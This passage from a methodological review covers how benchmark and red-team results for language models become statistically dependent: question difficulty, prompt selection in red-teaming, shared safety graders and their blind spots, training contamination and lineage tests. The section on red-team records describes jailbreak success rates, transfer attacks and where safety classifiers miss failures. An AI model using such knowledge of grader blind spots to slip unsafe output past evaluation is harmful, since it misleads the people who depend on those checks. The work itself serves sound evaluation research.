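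*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence from 62 questions and ten models. People rated how closely each response matched an expert's reference answer. Ratings for eight of the models correlated at 0.90 across questions, and at 0.84 after adjusting for each question's average rating. Ratings for Claude and Gemini were nearly uncorrelated with each other and with the rest. The question average is an imperfect measure of how hard a question was for the eight, because it includes Claude and Gemini, whose ratings varied much more. The same raters also judged every model against the same reference answers, so the eight may simply have departed from those answers in similar ways.

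### Dependence between questions

IRT can also test for dependence between questions, with models as the respondents and ability as the common cause to remove. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) defines local independence as the assumption that a student's answers to two questions are related only through the student's ability. The usual check, Yen's Q3, correlates the residuals of two questions across respondents, and analysts often examine pairs with correlations above 0.2.

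*AI Cartography* gives the corresponding result for a model in which each right or wrong answer depends on an unobserved, normally distributed score. Two questions are locally independent exactly when the error terms of their scores have zero covariance. A nonzero covariance corresponds to a bidirected edge, as do Federiakin's residual correlations between benchmarks.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) fitted an IRT model that allows for guessing to the answers of more than 3,000 language models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. The IRT model gave each language model a single ability per benchmark and fitted acceptably or well on all five benchmarks, with an average RMSEA between 0.04 and 0.07. One ability therefore describes the answers within a benchmark reasonably well, but a good overall fit does not rule out dependence between particular questions.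 The 5,600 HellaSwag questions in the paper's question bank form about 15.7 million pairs. If only 1% of these pairs were dependent, about 157,000 would be, enough to include many near-duplicates or groups of leaked questions.

Q3 can find such pairs, but it is biased. Estimating ability from the same answers forces each model's residuals to sum to roughly zero, which pushes Q3 slightly below zero on average. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) estimates ability without the two items under test. This avoids the negative bias but creates a positive one, since any error in the ability estimate affects both residuals. The solution is to simulate data that satisfy local independence exactly, run the same analysis on them, and flag only pairs whose Q3 is larger in magnitude than 95% of the simulated values. The same kind of simulation would give a reference for the residual correlations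 between models.

Local independence between questions does not imply independence between models. A high Q3 for two questions means that the same models tend to succeed on both, beyond what ability predicts. If a misconception leads every model to miss one question, Q3 does not detect it, because the error does not vary between models and only raises the question's estimated difficulty.

### Why training overlap remains unidentified

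Several of these analyses find that models from different developers get the same questions wrong more often than their accuracies imply. Goel and colleagues treat question difficulty as a minor influence on the rise in similarity, while Jo and colleagues find that including it removes most of the measured dependence. Both findings can be correct, since the first concerns a trend and the second a level, but neither supports reading the raw level of agreement as a sign of shared training.

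The evidence on model families also conflicts. Kim and colleagues find that models agree more when they share a company or an architecture, and the Hugging Face clusters are consistent with this. Fortuna and Bertalanič find that models of the same family are not distinguishably more correlated than others. Their study included only 15 models, so it may have had too few related pairs to detect a difference. Family may also affect which wrong option a model chooses more than it affects numerical estimates.

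Even consistent results would not always separate the effects of shared training data from question difficulty. Overlapping training data can make models err on the same questions only through something that differs between questions, such as how often the relevant fact appears in the data. If this affects every model, IRT includes it in its difficulty estimates. Suppose the hard questions in the opening example are hard only because a web crawl that both developers used lacks the necessary facts. The correlation of 0.64 then comes entirely from shared training data, but a null model that includes difficulty would explain all of it as question difficulty. The results would be the same if the questions were hard because they required long calculations.

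If training data overlap affects only some of the models, their errors can remain dependent after adjusting for question difficulty. All pairs of models face the same questions, so differences between pairs are therefore the most useful evidence. But models with the same training data often also share a base model, fine-tuning method or developer. Some may also share habits that have little to do with knowledge, such as the preference for certain answer letters that Ali detected by rotating the options. Kim and colleagues' regressions include company, architecture, size and accuracy, but no measure of which documents two models share.

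## Red-team results: selected prompts and shared graders

A red-team result is an entry in a score table that records whether a prompt provoked unwanted behaviour from a model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes such an entry by its prompt, its target system and settings, and the judge that decides whether the response counts as a successful attack. Two models' entries can depend on each other because of how the testers chose the prompts or because one judge graded every response, even if the models share no weakness.

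Many reports give only each model's overall attack success rate, which doesn't show whether two models fail on the same prompts. Breaking the rate down by type of harm adds little. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) correlates models' rates across five harm categories and finds 0.97 for one pair, but calls these figures very noisy. With five points, a correlation of 0.9 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.99. The study used 80 prompts per category, so comparing models prompt by prompt would have given about 400 data points instead of five.

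### Prompts kept because they worked

Suppose two models each fail on 20% of prompts, independently of each other. Out of 100 prompts, the expected counts are:

| | Model 2 fails | Model 2 does not fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 fails | 4 | 16 |
| Model 1 does not fail | 16 | 64 |

A red team that saves only prompts that broke at least one of the models throws away the 64 in the last cell. Each model then fails on 20 of the remaining 36 prompts, or 56%, and both fail on 4, or 11%. The correlation between their failures is

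(0.111 − 0.556²) / (0.556 × 0.444) ≈ −0.80

If both models fail independently at rate p, the correlation between their failures after this selection is −(1 − p), which is closest to −1 for the safest models. The correlation is weaker if the team saves prompts that broke any model in a larger panel. With ten independent models, the correlation between any two is −0.03 if each fails on 20% of prompts and −0.11 if each fails on 1%.

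The DAG for two models is

model 1 fails → prompt saved ← model 2 fails

Analysing the saved prompts means conditioning on the collider. Both failures are ancestors of the selection variable, so the MAG joins them with an undirected edge. In the summary graph, both failures move into the set v, and a full line joins them. Neither graph has a bidirected edge, which is correct because no hidden variable affects both models.

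Now suppose that the models do share a weakness, because some hidden feature of the prompts tends to break both. Without selection, the MAG and the summary graph would each have a bidirected edge. With selection, each has the same undirected edge as before, so neither graph shows the shared weakness. (A ribbonless graph would keep both the bidirected and the undirected edge.) The correlation among saved prompts does not reveal it either. If both models fail on 12 of the 100 prompts, their failures correlate at 0.50 across all prompts but at −0.40 across the saved ones. The correlation among saved prompts can never be positive, because at least one model failed on each of them.

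The team can avoid this problem by counting the prompts it discards, since that count is the missing cell. Without it, an analyst could estimate the cell as 16 × 16 / 4 = 64, but only by assuming that the models fail independently, which is the assumption the analyst wants to test.

### Prompts that broke a third model

Testers may instead develop prompts on one system and use them against others, which Chouldechova and colleagues call transfer attacks. Suppose the testers keep only the prompts that broke one model, then use them to compare two other models. If all three models fail independently, this selection doesn't affect the correlation between the two compared models' failures, because those failures don't influence which prompts the testers keep.

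Selecting prompts that broke a third model changes the correlation between the first two models' failures if some prompts are stronger than others. If 20% of prompts are strong and break any model with probability 0.8, while the rest do so with probability 0.05, each model fails on 20% of prompts and two models' failures correlate at 0.56. Among the prompts that broke the third model, 80% are strong. The first two models fail on 65% of the selected prompts, and their correlation falls to 0.40 because the selection partly holds strength fixed. But if only 2% of prompts are strong, the same selection raises the correlation from 0.18 to 0.58, because the selected prompts are a more even mixture of strong and weak. The MAG has a bidirected edge in every case, but the size of the correlation applies only to prompts chosen in the same way.

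A third model can also create a dependence where there was none. Suppose one feature, present in 20% of prompts, always breaks model 1, and an unrelated feature, also present in 20%, always breaks model 2. The third model has both weaknesses, and nothing else breaks any of the models. The DAG contains the path

model 1 fails ← feature 1 → model 3 fails ← feature 2 → model 2 fails

Among the prompts that broke model 3, the other two models' failures correlate at −0.80, as in the first example. This time neither failure is an ancestor of the selection variable, so the MAG and the summary graph both have a bidirected edge, even though no feature affects both models. Wermuth points out that conditioning on a common effect of two hidden variables can produce a dashed line this way. A bidirected edge between two models' failures is therefore evidence of a hidden common cause only if the analyst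 knows nobody selected the prompts like this.

Benchmark curators often filter questions by difficulty, and the effect again depends on how they do it. If people rate the questions before any model answers them, the filter acts on a common cause and usually weakens the dependence. In the earlier example with half easy and half hard questions, keeping only the hard ones would reduce the correlation from 0.64 to zero. Keeping the questions that at least one of the compared models got wrong would condition on a collider.

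### One grader for every model

Return to the two models that fail independently on 20% of prompts, with no selection. Suppose one grader scores every response and, on the same 10% of prompts, wrongly marks both models' responses as failures, perhaps because those prompts mention weapons. The recorded failure rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. The grader records a failure for both models on 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.136 of prompts, so the correlation is

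(0.136 − 0.28²) / (0.28 × 0.72) ≈ 0.29

The grader's overall accuracy would not reveal this. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected recorded rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true failure rate, TPR is the share of real failures that the grader catches, and FPR is the share of safe responses that it wrongly marks. With a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.1, the recorded rate is 0.28 whether the false alarms fall on the same prompts for both models or on unrelated ones. The correlation is 0.29 in the first case and zero in the second.

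Shared misses are much harder to detect. If the grader instead overlooks every failure on the same 10% of prompts, the correlation between recorded failures is only 0.02. A low correlation is therefore weak evidence that the grader has no such blind spots, which are a greater danger when people treat passed tests as assurance.

If people also check the responses, the false-alarm example has four observed variables, and the MAG has the same form as the one for two randomised treatments:

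real failure 1 → recorded failure 1 ↔ recorded failure 2 ← real failure 2

The graph has no edge between the models' real failures, so the models have no shared weakness, and the bidirected edge between their recorded failures comes from the grader. If the models did share a weakness, a second bidirected edge would join the real failures. Without the human labels, the analyst has only the two recorded failures and the bidirected edge between them, which could come from either a shared weakness or the grader.

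Real graders make errors that cluster on certain kinds of request. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight graders to the same 1,040 responses, half from Llama-2 and half from Llama-3. Attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One of the graders, OpenAI's moderation tool, flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that the human annotator did not count as successes. Of these, 32 appeared to be refusals, mostly of requests about weapons. Another grader missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 real failures, and 14 of those 16 were responses to requests for misinformation.

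The moderation tool made fewer such false alarms for Llama-2, only 11, so its errors depended on the responses as well as the prompts. That dependence would produce less correlation than in the example, but it can distort comparisons between models. The tool found a larger gap in vulnerability, with 7.7% for Llama-3 and 3.5% for Llama-2, than the human labels did, with 5.0% and 4.2%. Those labels came from a single annotator, so they are not a perfect standard either.

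Results from different papers may also share a grader. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that ten used Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta.

### More calls and more graders

Querying a grader repeatedly reduces random error but not consistent errors. In *Circuits of LLM Classifiers*, Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues (2026) queried eight LLM classifiers 100 times each on 20 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Each prompt contained a user's request and a model's response, and the classifier decided whether the response was unsafe.

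For repeated calls on the same prompt, the correlations between classifiers, averaged over prompts, ranged from −0.10 to 0.15. When Khalaf and colleagues pooled the calls from all 20 prompts, correlations reached 0.69. They also tested whether all eight classifiers were jointly independent within each prompt, and rejected independence for one prompt out of 20, the number expected by chance at the 5% level.

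The two sets of correlations differ because one is computed over repeated calls on the same prompt and the other across prompts. A feature of a response that misleads all eight classifiers is the same on every call, so it can make their answers correlate across prompts but not within one. Near-independence within a prompt is therefore not evidence that the classifiers make independent errors. The figure of 0.69 does not measure shared error either, because accurate classifiers should also agree about which responses are unsafe.

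Measuring shared error requires correct labels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared nine LLM judges with such labels and found a mean error correlation of 0.39. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, or 51 in total, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a mean error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges that chose the better of two responses. A standard formula for the number of independent judges that would carry the same evidence is

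k / [1 + (k − 1) ρ]

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the mean error correlation. It gives about 2.2 for the nine judges and 3.5 for the ten. In the second study, changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

Using a different grader for each model still helps. If each grader wrongly marks 10% of prompts and the graders' errors correlate at 0.39, the correlation between the recorded failures falls from 0.29 to 0.11.

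### The same prompts on 150 models

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, collected much more detailed records. They took 75 small base models, three for each of 25 sets of pretraining data, and safety-trained two copies of each on the same examples in different orders. They then sampled 20 responses from each of the 150 models to each of 3,212 adversarial prompts from public sources.

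The table compares pairs of models using the share of each model's responses to each prompt that were not refusals. Among the prompts where this share was at least 90% for the first model, the last column gives the percentage where it was also at least 90% for the second.

| What the pair shares | Correlation across prompts | Prompts that carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data | 0.984 | 75.0% |
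| Pretraining data only | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Sharing the pretraining data adds 0.03 to the correlation, and sharing the pretraining run adds another 0.17. In these models, a common base model therefore explains failures on the same prompts much better than overlapping data does. The models have at most one billion parameters, so larger ones may differ.

The correlation of 0.779 between models that share neither is harder to explain. All the models had the same kind of safety training, answered the same prompts and had the same grader. The figure also can't be compared with a correlation between single outcomes, because Chang and colleagues correlated rates and corrected them for sampling noise. In the earlier example with 20% strong prompts, single outcomes correlate at 0.56, but the underlying rates correlate at 1.

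Some prompts work better than others across models, and this obscures some of the differences between pairs of models. On 1,212 of the prompts, each combining one of 91 attack templates with one of 300 harmful requests, sharing a pretraining run added 0.21 to the correlation. After Chang and colleagues removed the average effect of each template and each request, sharing a run added 0.53.

They also corrected for luck in selecting prompts. A prompt can rank among a model's most effective partly because of which responses happened to be sampled, which makes it look less effective on any other model. They therefore used half of each model's responses to choose its most effective tenth of prompts, and the other half to measure its failure rate on them. Models from another pretraining run on the same data failed on these prompts 93% as often as the original model.

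WildGuard, the classifier used as the grader, put the average non-refusal rate at 0.528, but correcting for its errors reduced this to 0.278. If all the excess came from the same prompts for every model, it would create a correlation of 0.47 between single outcomes of two models that actually failed independently. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models to check the effect of a shared pretraining run. In these responses, sharing a run added 0.156 to the correlation between models using the human labels and 0.203 using WildGuard's. The grader therefore doesn't explain the whole effect, although the interval around the human-label figure is wide, from 0.036 to 0.294.

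### What a red-team record needs

To distinguish a shared weakness from selection or grading, an analyst needs four kinds of information:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Every prompt tried, including those that broke no model | Avoids conditioning on the compared models' failures |
| Each prompt's origin, including any model that testers developed or filtered it on | Shows whether selection could have created or changed a dependence |
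| The grader's version, instructions and cutoff, with human labels for a sample | Separates shared grading errors from shared failures |
| Every response from repeated runs, with the system's settings | Separates sampling noise from differences between prompts |

The cutoff matters because many graders give a score that the tester converts to success or failure. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, one grader's scores from 1 to 5 gave an attack success rate of 4.6% with a cutoff of 3, but 1.3% when only the top score counted.

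Repeated runs are of little use if the testers record only whether any attempt succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a prompt with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Counting any success also changes the correlation between models. With 20% strong prompts, it falls from 0.56 for single attempts to 0.23 if testers try each prompt ten times and count any success as a failure of the model. An analyst can calculate both figures from the individual responses, but only the second from the combined outcomes. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing logs were not detailed enough.

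## Experiments that change the suspected common cause

Two models may get the same questions wrong because they learned from the same documents or because the questions are hard, and a table of scores collected without intervention can look the same in both cases. An experimenter can distinguish these explanations by controlling the suspected cause. If a hidden factor C is the only reason that results A and B are dependent, holding C fixed will remove the dependence. If the dependence only shrinks, something else contributes to it. Setting C at random also removes every arrow into C in the causal graph, so nothing can confound C's effect on the results.

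An experimenter can also leave C varying but stop A and B from sharing it. Suppose that, for each model, one randomly drawn grader marks two tests. Differences in leniency between graders then make the two scores correlate across models. Drawing a second grader for the second test removes this correlation without changing the distribution of either score.

### Shared seeds and shared prompts

Ali did the equivalent with random seeds, which determine the random numbers a language model uses to choose its words. In each of twelve experiments, one model answered the same questions 30 to 100 times, and every answer had its own seed. Each pass through the questions is one unit.

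For every pair of questions, Ali computed the correlation between right and wrong answers across passes, leaving out questions that the model almost always or almost never got right. The test uses the largest eigenvalue of the resulting correlation matrix, which pools many weak correlations. If all n questions correlate equally at κ, the largest true eigenvalue is

1 + (n − 1) κ

If the questions are independent, every true eigenvalue is 1, but with only K passes, noise spreads the estimates up to about

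(1 + √(n/K))²

For 173 questions and 100 passes, this limit is 5.36. A correlation of 0.025 between two questions would be a quarter of its standard error, so nobody could detect it from that pair alone. When Ali simulated a shared factor that produced correlations of about this size among all 173 questions, the eigenvalue test detected it every time.

None of the twelve experiments had an eigenvalue above the limit. Ali then gave all the questions in a pass the same seed, or put the same five worked examples before each of them and changed the examples between passes. The results for MMLU, with 100 passes each, were:

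| Model | What the questions in a pass share | Limit | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Nothing that varies | 2.74 | 2.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Seed | 2.69 | 10.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Worked examples | 3.86 | 4.77 |
| Llama-3-8B | Nothing that varies | 5.36 | 4.97 |
| Llama-3-8B | Worked examples | 6.89 | 11.31 |

With the seed shared and then separated, the DAGs are

question 1 ← seed → question 2

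seed 1 → question 1,  seed 2 → question 2

If nobody records the seeds, the MAG has a bidirected edge between the questions in the first case and no edge in the second. The worked examples have similar graphs, except that their comparison runs remove the common cause by using the same prompt on every pass.

A shared seed affects which answer letters the model chooses. If the random numbers favour B when the model chooses a letter, they favour B for every question in the pass. The model then does better on questions whose answer is B and worse on the others. These gains and losses cancel in the total score, so comparing the number of correct answers per pass would not have revealed the problem. Llama-3-8B tended to copy the answer letters from the worked examples. Qwen2.5-7B did not, but its answers still agreed more between passes that shared an example.

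The test can miss dependence within small groups of questions. When Ali simulated a factor shared by nine questions, the test detected it at most a quarter of the time, even when the factor was four times as strong as one it always detected across 173 questions. The twelve results are therefore stronger evidence against dependence across many questions than against dependence within small groups.

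### Moving the correct answer to another letter

Ali also compared 24 models from ten families on 500 MMLU questions, treating each model as a unit. In this comparison, a model's ability is a common cause of all its results, so the null model was an item response theory (IRT) model with one ability per model. The first component of the correlation matrix closely followed overall accuracy. The second had an eigenvalue of 49.9, more than the null models that fitted the first component could explain. It could have represented a kind of knowledge that some models have and others lack.

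Ali asked every question four times, moving the options along by one letter each time, to test whether the second component reflected missing knowledge or a preference for certain letters. Its weights followed the letter (correlations of 0.60 to 0.64) and barely followed the question (−0.06 to 0.16), as expected from a letter preference. Much of this came from one model, Llama-3.2-1B, which chose A in 81% of its replies to the original questions. Removing it lowered the eigenvalue to 35.0, within the range of a null model that allows for guessing.

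In the DAG, a model's letter preference affects every question that the model has to guess:

question 1 ← letter preference → question 2

Rotating the options leaves the preference in place but changes which questions it helps. To remove most of its effect, Ali counted a question as correct only if the model answered correctly with the right option in each of the four positions. A model that guesses with a fixed letter preference has at most a 1 in 256 chance of doing this on any question, whatever the preference. The MAG still has an edge between every pair of questions because ability affects them all, so only the pattern and size of the correlations could show that the letter preference mattered.

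After this correction, a small excess remained, with p-values of 0.026 and 0.041 under two null models. It depended mainly on two pairs of near-duplicates, Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B. Their residual correlations were the highest of all 276 pairs, at 0.40 and 0.27. Keeping only one model from each group of close relatives removed the excess, but removing the same number of other models at random did not. The null model assumes that language models are independent once ability is known, and near-duplicates can violate this assumption even if no two questions share anything beyond ability.

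If a second ability had affected about a third of the questions and been as strong as the first, the test would have detected it more than 90% of the time. The test would have detected an ability half as strong only about a fifth of the time, so it could have missed a moderate shared gap in knowledge. Ali did not test whether the near-duplicates fail together because of common training data or for some other reason. Testing that would require experiments on the training itself.

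### Planting benchmark material in training data

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) took a partly trained version of OLMo-2-1B, a model with public training data, and continued training it with the answers to one benchmark mixed in. They repeated this for each benchmark in a set, testing the model on the whole set each time. Training on one benchmark's answers often changed accuracy on others. For example, training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. Exposure to one benchmark can therefore be a common cause of two scores.

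Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, separated the effects on questions the model had seen, other questions from the same benchmark, and a different benchmark. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half of a benchmark's questions, or on reworded versions that require the same solution. The table gives changes in percentage points for MuSR, for the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic and for the programming tasks in MBPP:

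| Training material | Seen half | Unseen half | Different benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | TrueDetective: −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | ARC-Challenge: −0.6 |
| MBPP, exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | HumanEval: −6.1 |
| MBPP, reworded | +8.7 | +7.2 | HumanEval: +11.7 |

In the first two rows, exposure seems to affect only one of the two benchmarks. In the last row, it affects both, although the 11.7-point gain is only about twice its standard error. The lack of transfer from MuSR is also weak evidence, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on TrueDetective and may have been unable to show an improvement. Olmo 3 had already seen about half of ZebraLogic in training, including many of the "unseen" questions.

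Planting test questions during pretraining had a narrower effect. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models on the same text, except that one model in each pair also received test questions, each copied a random number of times between 0 and 256. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens (pieces of text), a single copy raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks. But models that had seen some of a benchmark's questions mostly did no better on the rest, and on WinoGrande they did worse. The effect may have been broader in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment because they also trained on worked solutions from a stronger model, which could teach a method as well as an answer.

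The size of the effect depends on the amount and timing of exposure. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's full training run, four copies of a question raised accuracy by about one point and 144 copies by 19. *Hubble*'s smaller models forgot material that appeared only in the first quarter of training. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) pretrained dozens of models with different numbers of copies of the MATH test set, and scores rose with both the number of copies and model size. *Gaperon* (2025) deliberately added test questions late in the training of French-English models and found smaller gains than expected.

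Exposure can also make two benchmarks look less related. Suppose two scores with variance 1 correlate at 0.64, and differences in exposure add 0.5 to the variance of each. If the two exposures are unrelated, the correlation falls to 0.64 / 1.5, or 0.43. If one exposure raises both scores equally, the correlation rises to 1.14 / 1.5, or 0.76. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), training every model on the task before testing it brought the rankings on two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, into closer agreement, which fits the case of unrelated exposures. A low correlation in a public table is therefore not evidence that training exposure had no effect.

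The *Hubble* models could also help in studying correlated errors between models, where the units are questions. Suppose two models always correctly answer questions they saw in training, and each independently has a 50% chance of answering any other question correctly. Their results correlate at 0.33 if both saw the same random half of the questions, and at zero if each saw a separately drawn half. Two of the 8-billion-parameter *Hubble* models received the same planted questions. Without training new models, an analyst could compare how strongly their errors correlate with how strongly errors correlate between the corresponding models that received no planted questions.

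### Why the planting has to be random

Unless exposure is randomly assigned, it may depend on a problem's difficulty. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data and found that easier problems from the programming site CodeForces were more likely to have reworded duplicates there. Comparing the model's accuracy on problems with and without duplicates would therefore mix the effects of exposure and difficulty. Exposure is also hard to measure, since none of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they had found.

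Dropping the exposed questions may not solve the problem. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a correct answer, and half are hard, with a 10% chance, so the true score is 50%. If the model has memorised 60% of the hard questions, it scores 77%. Dropping the memorised questions lowers its score only to 67%, because most of the remaining questions are easy.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers insert some test questions into the training data at known, random rates. The developer can use these questions to learn how the model behaves differently on memorised and new questions, then estimate which other test questions the model has memorised. If memorisation depends on difficulty, the developer must also predict how the model would have done on the memorised questions if it had not seen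 them. In their simulations, ten inserted examples were enough to calibrate simple detectors of memorisation. The detectors worked almost perfectly for questions that appeared at least 64 times, but were little better than chance for those that appeared once. When a question appears only a few times, the developer's record of the training data is much more informative than the model's behaviour.

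### Testing whether two models have a common ancestor

Near-duplicates such as the two Phi models have a known relationship, but the relationships among many models on public leaderboards are unknown. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests of whether two models started from separate random weights. The simplest ones rely on the fact that a model's hidden units (its internal computing elements) are numbered arbitrarily.

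1. In one layer, match each hidden unit of the first model to the most similar unit of the second, using their weights or their activity on the same input, with no unit used twice.
2. Check whether matched units tend to have similar positions in the two models. If the models started separately, the matching is equally likely to be any reordering of the units. A fine-tuned model largely keeps its base model's order.
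3. Calculate a p-value for each layer and combine them.

The null distribution is exact if training treats all hidden units alike, as the usual methods do. Zhu and colleagues applied the tests to 21 models from six families, all with the Llama-7B architecture. Of the 210 pairs, 69 had a common ancestor, and the tests identified all of them. They even linked Llama 2 to a descendant trained on 750 billion more tokens. A related test works for models with different architectures and can identify individual layers copied from one model to another, but its p-values are only approximate.

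Similar outputs are an unreliable sign that two models share an ancestor, and different outputs do not rule it out. CodeLlama's predictions differed more from those of its ancestor, Llama 2, than two independently trained models' predictions differed from each other.

However, the tests provide no evidence about shared training data. Zhu and colleagues trained two OLMo models on the same data from different starting weights, and the tests correctly classified them as independent. They would also classify two models as independent if one had learned from the other's outputs but had separate starting weights. The tests also need access to the weights, so they cannot explain why Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra-X-v3 gave nearly identical wrong answers.

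For open models, lineage can become an observed variable in the graph:

score 1 ← lineage → score 2

An analyst could compare each of the 1,216 Open LLM Leaderboard models without a base-model label against a list of likely ancestors, then hold lineage fixed or keep only one model per lineage. When models are the variables, the analyst could also use lineage labels to formally check the clusters that Jo and colleagues matched to provenance by eye. If excess agreement persists between models of different lineages, a common ancestor cannot explain it, but shared data still could.

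### Testing for memorised labels

Conditional independence tests can also provide evidence of memorisation. In *Embedded Conditional Independence Tests for Large Language Model Generated Text*, Simnacher, Keilbar and colleagues (2026) gave language models speeches from the German Parliament to summarise, then tested whether a summary contained information about the speaker's faction or gender beyond what was in the speech.

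If the model has never learned anything about these speeches or speakers, the summary depends only on the speech, the model's unrelated training and random sampling. The summary and the speaker's faction are then independent given the speech. If the training data included the speech with its speaker, or other speeches by the same person, there is a second path:

faction → training data → summary

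Holding the speech fixed does not block this path. Memorisation creates the dependence, for example, in a simple predictor that estimates a case's label by averaging the labels of the k most similar training cases. If the case was in the training data, its own label makes up 1/k of the prediction, including the part of the label that the case's other features cannot predict. In simulations, the test detected the dependence more often when k was small. When the test cases were new, the test rejected independence about 5% of the time, as it should.

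Simnacher and colleagues found that the summaries contained additional information about faction and gender for both language models and every text representation they tried. Memorisation is a plausible explanation, but the test has to replace each speech with a list of numbers. If these numbers omit a detail of the speech that reveals the faction, and the summary keeps that detail, the test can reject independence without any memorisation. The same problem arises when adjusting for a noisy measure of a common cause.

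In a benchmark, the question would replace the speech and the answer key would replace the faction. The test doesn't work if the question fully determines the answer, as in arithmetic, because the key then adds no information. The test could work with mistakes in the key, or with arbitrary codes randomly assigned to the questions. If a model reproduces such a code when given only the question, the code must have been in its training data. If two models do so, both were trained on material from the benchmark, which is direct evidence for a particular common cause of their results.

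### A design with two random exposures

No published experiment appears to have randomised exposure to two benchmarks across many training runs and then tested the independences between the scores. Jin and colleagues' fine-tuning check had only one result per base model. The design below uses the graph with two randomised treatments and would repeat the training often enough to estimate correlations.

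1. Choose a base model with public training data, and two benchmarks that it has not seen. Split each benchmark in half and write reworded versions of one half.
2. Fine-tune 80 copies of the base model. Randomly assign 20 to receive material for both benchmarks, 20 for only the first, 20 for only the second and 20 for neither. Replace missing material with ordinary examples so that every run has the same amount of data, and use a new seed and data order each time.
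3. Freeze the weights and test every model on the unseen halves, with a separate seed for each answer and a scoring rule that needs no grader. Keep all 80 results.

Let t1 and t2 be the exposures, and y1 and y2 the scores. The base model is the same in every run, so it cannot make the scores correlate. The assumed graph is

t1 → y1,  t2 → y2

It implies that t1 is independent of y2, that t2 is independent of y1, and that the two scores are independent of each other, both overall and among runs with the same exposures. The following outcomes would count against it:

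| Outcome | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| t1 changes y2, or t2 changes y1 | The graph lacks an arrow from an exposure to the other score |
| The scores correlate among runs with the same exposures | The graph lacks a bidirected edge, because something else that varies between runs affects both scores |
| t1 does not change y1, or t2 does not change y2 | An assumed arrow is missing or too weak to detect, so the experiment says little about shared exposure |

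The same runs can show what would happen if one decision had determined both exposures. Among the 40 models that received material for both benchmarks or neither, exposure acts as a single common cause. Suppose each exposure raises the score on its benchmark by 10 points, about the gain Spiesberger and colleagues found on unseen MuSR questions at a realistic level of contamination, and other differences between runs have a standard deviation of 5 points. The two scores should then correlate at 0.5 in these 40 runs, at −0.5 in the 40 runs with only one kind of material, and at zero overall. With the exposures held fixed, the correlation should be zero in every group.

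Spillover would change this pattern. If each exposure also raised the other benchmark's score by 6 points, it would be a common cause of both scores, and they would correlate at 0.51 across all 80 runs even though the developer had assigned the exposures independently. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge would be a useful second pair of benchmarks, because an experiment that found no spillover between them would probably be too insensitive to detect it.

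With a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% interval for each effect would be about ±2.2 points. The experiment would almost certainly detect a 6-point spillover, but would detect a 3-point one only about three times in four. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.31 between scores with exposures held fixed. A weaker common cause could therefore exist even if the experiment failed to refute the graph. All these figures depend on the assumed standard deviation, which a few pilot runs could check.

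Spiesberger and colleagues' realistic fine-tuning runs took about five to eight hours each on one GPU, so 80 runs would need 400 to 640 GPU hours. That is roughly $1,200 to $1,900 at an assumed price of $3 an hour, plus the cost of writing the material. Pretraining is far more expensive, and the *Hubble* project used 200,000 GPU hours. Bordt and Pawelczyk reduced such costs by running ten experiments within one training run, after checking that the experiments did not noticeably affect one another. That approach can measure the effects of exposure, but it cannot replace the 80 runs needed to estimate a correlation across models, because each training run gives only one pair of scores.

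Fine-tuning may also exaggerate the effect of exposure, since models tend to forget test questions they saw only early in pretraining. The results would apply to one base model and one kind of material, and a larger model might memorise more. The results would show how much correlation a known difference in exposure can produce. To explain the correlation in a public leaderboard, an analyst would also need to know how much exposure differed among the listed models, which developers rarely disclose.
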